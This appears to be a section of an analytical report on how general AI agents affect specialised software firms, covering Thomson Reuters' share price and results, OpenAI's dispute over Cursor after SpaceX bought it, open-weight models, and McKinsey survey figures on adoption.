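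The timing suggests that the plug-ins contributed, but Thomson Reuters' shares were already falling. They lost about 22 per cent in 2025 and about another 18 per cent in 2026 before their worst day, which left them down 33 per cent for the year. Morgan Stanley's analysts also attributed investors' pessimism about the company to competition from "specialized AI tools", so some investors who sold may have expected it to lose customers to newer specialists rather than to a general agent.

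A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so a small change in their expectations can move it a long way. In a simple model, a company's value is

V = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payment to shareholders, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the expected growth rate. With a payment of $100 million, a required return of 8 per cent and growth of 4 per cent, the company is worth $2.5 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3.1 per cent, its value falls to about $2.04 billion, or by 18 per cent. The company needn't have lost a single customer.

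One good quarter can't prove the investors wrong, because even after a year the difference between growth of 4 and 3.1 per cent would hardly show in the accounts. The February fall is good evidence that investors had become more worried about specialised software, but weak evidence that agents were replacing it.

Some of the worry faded within weeks. On 24 February, when Anthropic announced its partnerships, Thomson Reuters shares rose 11 per cent and RELX shares rose 5.5 per cent, according to the Law Gazette. This was only a partial recovery, because a share that has fallen 18 per cent must rise 22 per cent to regain its earlier price.

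### Thomson Reuters after the fall

The company's sales so far give little support to the fear that its customers would leave. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported revenue of $1.83 billion for July to September, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Legal revenue rose 9 per cent to $788 million. Operating profit fell 22 per cent, mainly because the previous year's figure included a gain from selling a stake in another business.

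Recurring revenue, which comes from continuing contracts such as subscriptions, also grew by 9 per cent and made up 88 per cent of the total. That growth would be unlikely if a large share of customers had not renewed, though price rises can make up for some lost customers. If a company loses 5 per cent of its customers and charges the rest 15 per cent more, its revenue still grows by about 9 per cent.

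The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) quotes an analyst who saw "no evidence to date of a slowdown" caused by companies built around AI. Thomson Reuters' own products that use generative AI accounted for about 34 per cent of the value of its contracts, up from 24 per cent in 2025. Executives expected to charge higher prices for agents, which suggests customers would pay extra for an agent from a familiar legal publisher.

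The legal division's profit margin fell from 49 to 46.6 per cent in the quarter, partly because of AI spending and partly because of $22 million in severance pay. The severance pay alone was 2.8 per cent of the division's revenue, more than the 2.4-point fall in the margin, so the results don't show that payments for AI had begun to reduce the division's profits.

Investors were less reassured. By 2 November, the share price had recovered much of its February loss and was down 6.3 per cent for the year. But it fell 7 per cent on the day of the results, and Li and Soni (2026) report in *Le chiffre d'affaires de Thomson Reuters progresse* that some investors feared rising AI spending would reduce profits. Their concern seems to have shifted from whether customers would leave to how much it would cost to keep them.

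Thomson Reuters also earns money by licensing content to AI developers, a role close to that of a component supplier. These licences helped raise one-off sales in its news division by 56 per cent, to $44 million. That is far less than the $788 million from legal customers, although news and legal research are different markets. Thomson Reuters has also developed its own language model and expected to announce the large American law firm Skadden as a customer for it. The model could make the company less dependent on developers such as Anthropic.

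Thomson Reuters is probably better protected than many of the companies whose shares fell, because it owns a large legal database. A company that sells only convenient forms or a pleasant interface would find it harder to raise its prices.

### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor started with much less private data. It sold programming software that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, while OpenAI and Anthropic also sold their own coding agents. Customers could choose between models in one program, which made Cursor useful, but a supplier could withdraw its models or sell directly to the same customers.

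A supplier that competes with its own customers can charge less than they can. Suppose a developer's monthly use costs Cursor $30 at the supplier's list price and costs the supplier $12 to provide. Each company also spends $10 on the rest of the product. Cursor charges $45 and makes $5. If the supplier sells its own agent for $35, it makes $13, while Cursor would lose $5 a month by matching that price.

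But the supplier would also earn less. It makes $18 a month when it sells through Cursor and only $13 when it sells directly for $35. Undercutting Cursor makes sense if the customer would otherwise have used another developer's model, since the supplier would then earn nothing from that customer. It could also make sense if the supplier wants to train on records of how people use its agent.

A dispute over Cursor's new owner tested the company's position. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, Elon Musk's SpaceX obtained an option in April 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, used the option in June and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the final day.

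OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Musk's companies as the reason for withdrawing its models from Cursor. OpenAI accused them of breaking earlier contracts and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, but said it would not provide future models to Cursor during that time.

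Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The share of revenue at risk could have been larger. If a fifth of customers used OpenAI's models for a quarter of their requests, those requests would make up 5 per cent of traffic, but some of those customers might have left Cursor to keep all their models in one place.

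Cursor kept its access. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement puts stronger limits on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*), so it is impossible to tell whether Cursor kept access at its old price.

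Having several suppliers helped Cursor. Anthropic, whose Claude models handled a large share of Cursor's work, promised more computing power for those models. Customers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts. A threat from Anthropic would have been much more serious, and Anthropic also sells a rival coding agent.

The case is weak evidence that model developers cut off specialists to take their customers, because OpenAI acted only after a competing developer had bought Cursor. It is better evidence that a specialist's access can depend on events unrelated to the quality of its product. SpaceX valued a specialised product at $60 billion, but Cursor's profits will now go to a maker of general models. Hanson's make-or-buy comparison allows for this result, since a firm can also buy its partner.

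### Open-weight models as a way out

A specialised firm can reduce its dependence on a model supplier by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that others can run and modify it. Cursor did this when it built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5. The developer can't switch off a copy that another company has downloaded, although it can stop publishing newer versions.

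Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. How much this lag matters depends on the product. A firm that extracts dates from contracts may hardly notice it, because a model from four months ago can already do the job. A coding agent's customers may compare it with the newest model available. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every three months, and the four-month lag also holds for long tasks, the best open-weight models would manage tasks only about 40 per cent as long.

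Open-weight models can also help firms that never use them, by limiting the price of closed models. For work that both do well, a closed model's developer can't charge far more than the cost of running an open-weight model, because customers would switch, though it can charge more for work the open-weight model can't yet do.

Using a Chinese model such as Kimi may bring political trouble instead of trouble with a supplier. Two US House committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. In their report, the committees propose banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and federal contract work. They also conclude that the United States has no open model with the price and performance the market needs.

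If the proposal became law, a firm that kept using a Chinese model could therefore lose its American government customers. Returning to a closed American model would make it dependent on a supplier again. Cursor can now also use Grok, its owner's model, but an independent specialist has no parent company to supply one.

### What companies are adopting

Tinkoff and colleagues report that in McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials to wider use, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

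The survey also lists several kinds of AI separately. It calls respondents "high performers" if they attribute at least 5 per cent of their organisation's earnings to AI and report significant value from it.

| Kind of AI that the organisation is scaling | High performers | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Specialised AI tools | 44% | 24% |
| Coding agents | 40% | 20% |
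| Other agents | 40% | 15% |

Most respondents were thus more likely to report wide use of specialised tools than of either kind of agent. High performers made more use of all these products. The gap in percentage points was widest for chatbots, but the ratio was highest for agents other than coding agents, which high performers were about 2.7 times as likely to be scaling. A well-run company may be better at adopting any technology, so this doesn't show that agents made the high performers successful. With only 92 high performers, each of their percentages could easily be off by 10 points.

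These categories don't cleanly separate general agents from specialised ones. McKinsey defines agents as systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own and are built on foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). CoCounsel would fit that definition, but a lawyer might reasonably report it as a specialised tool. The survey also counts organisations rather than spending, so a company that pays $20 million for specialised software and $1 million for a general agent counts once in each row.

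Wider use has not yet led more organisations to report higher profits. The share that credited AI with any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. That figure would not change if a company's gain grew from 1 to 4 per cent, but the share of high performers was also flat, at about 6 per cent. However, 80 per cent of workers said AI had made them more productive.

Sellers can earn revenue before their customers profit, but the lack of profit limits how much sellers can keep charging. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs, including payments for tokens, had already constrained their organisation's use of AI, but 60 per cent expected it to spend more on AI over the next year. A specialised firm that pays for a general model has to recover that cost from its customers' AI budgets, so it has a strong reason to use a cheaper model wherever they won't notice the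 difference.
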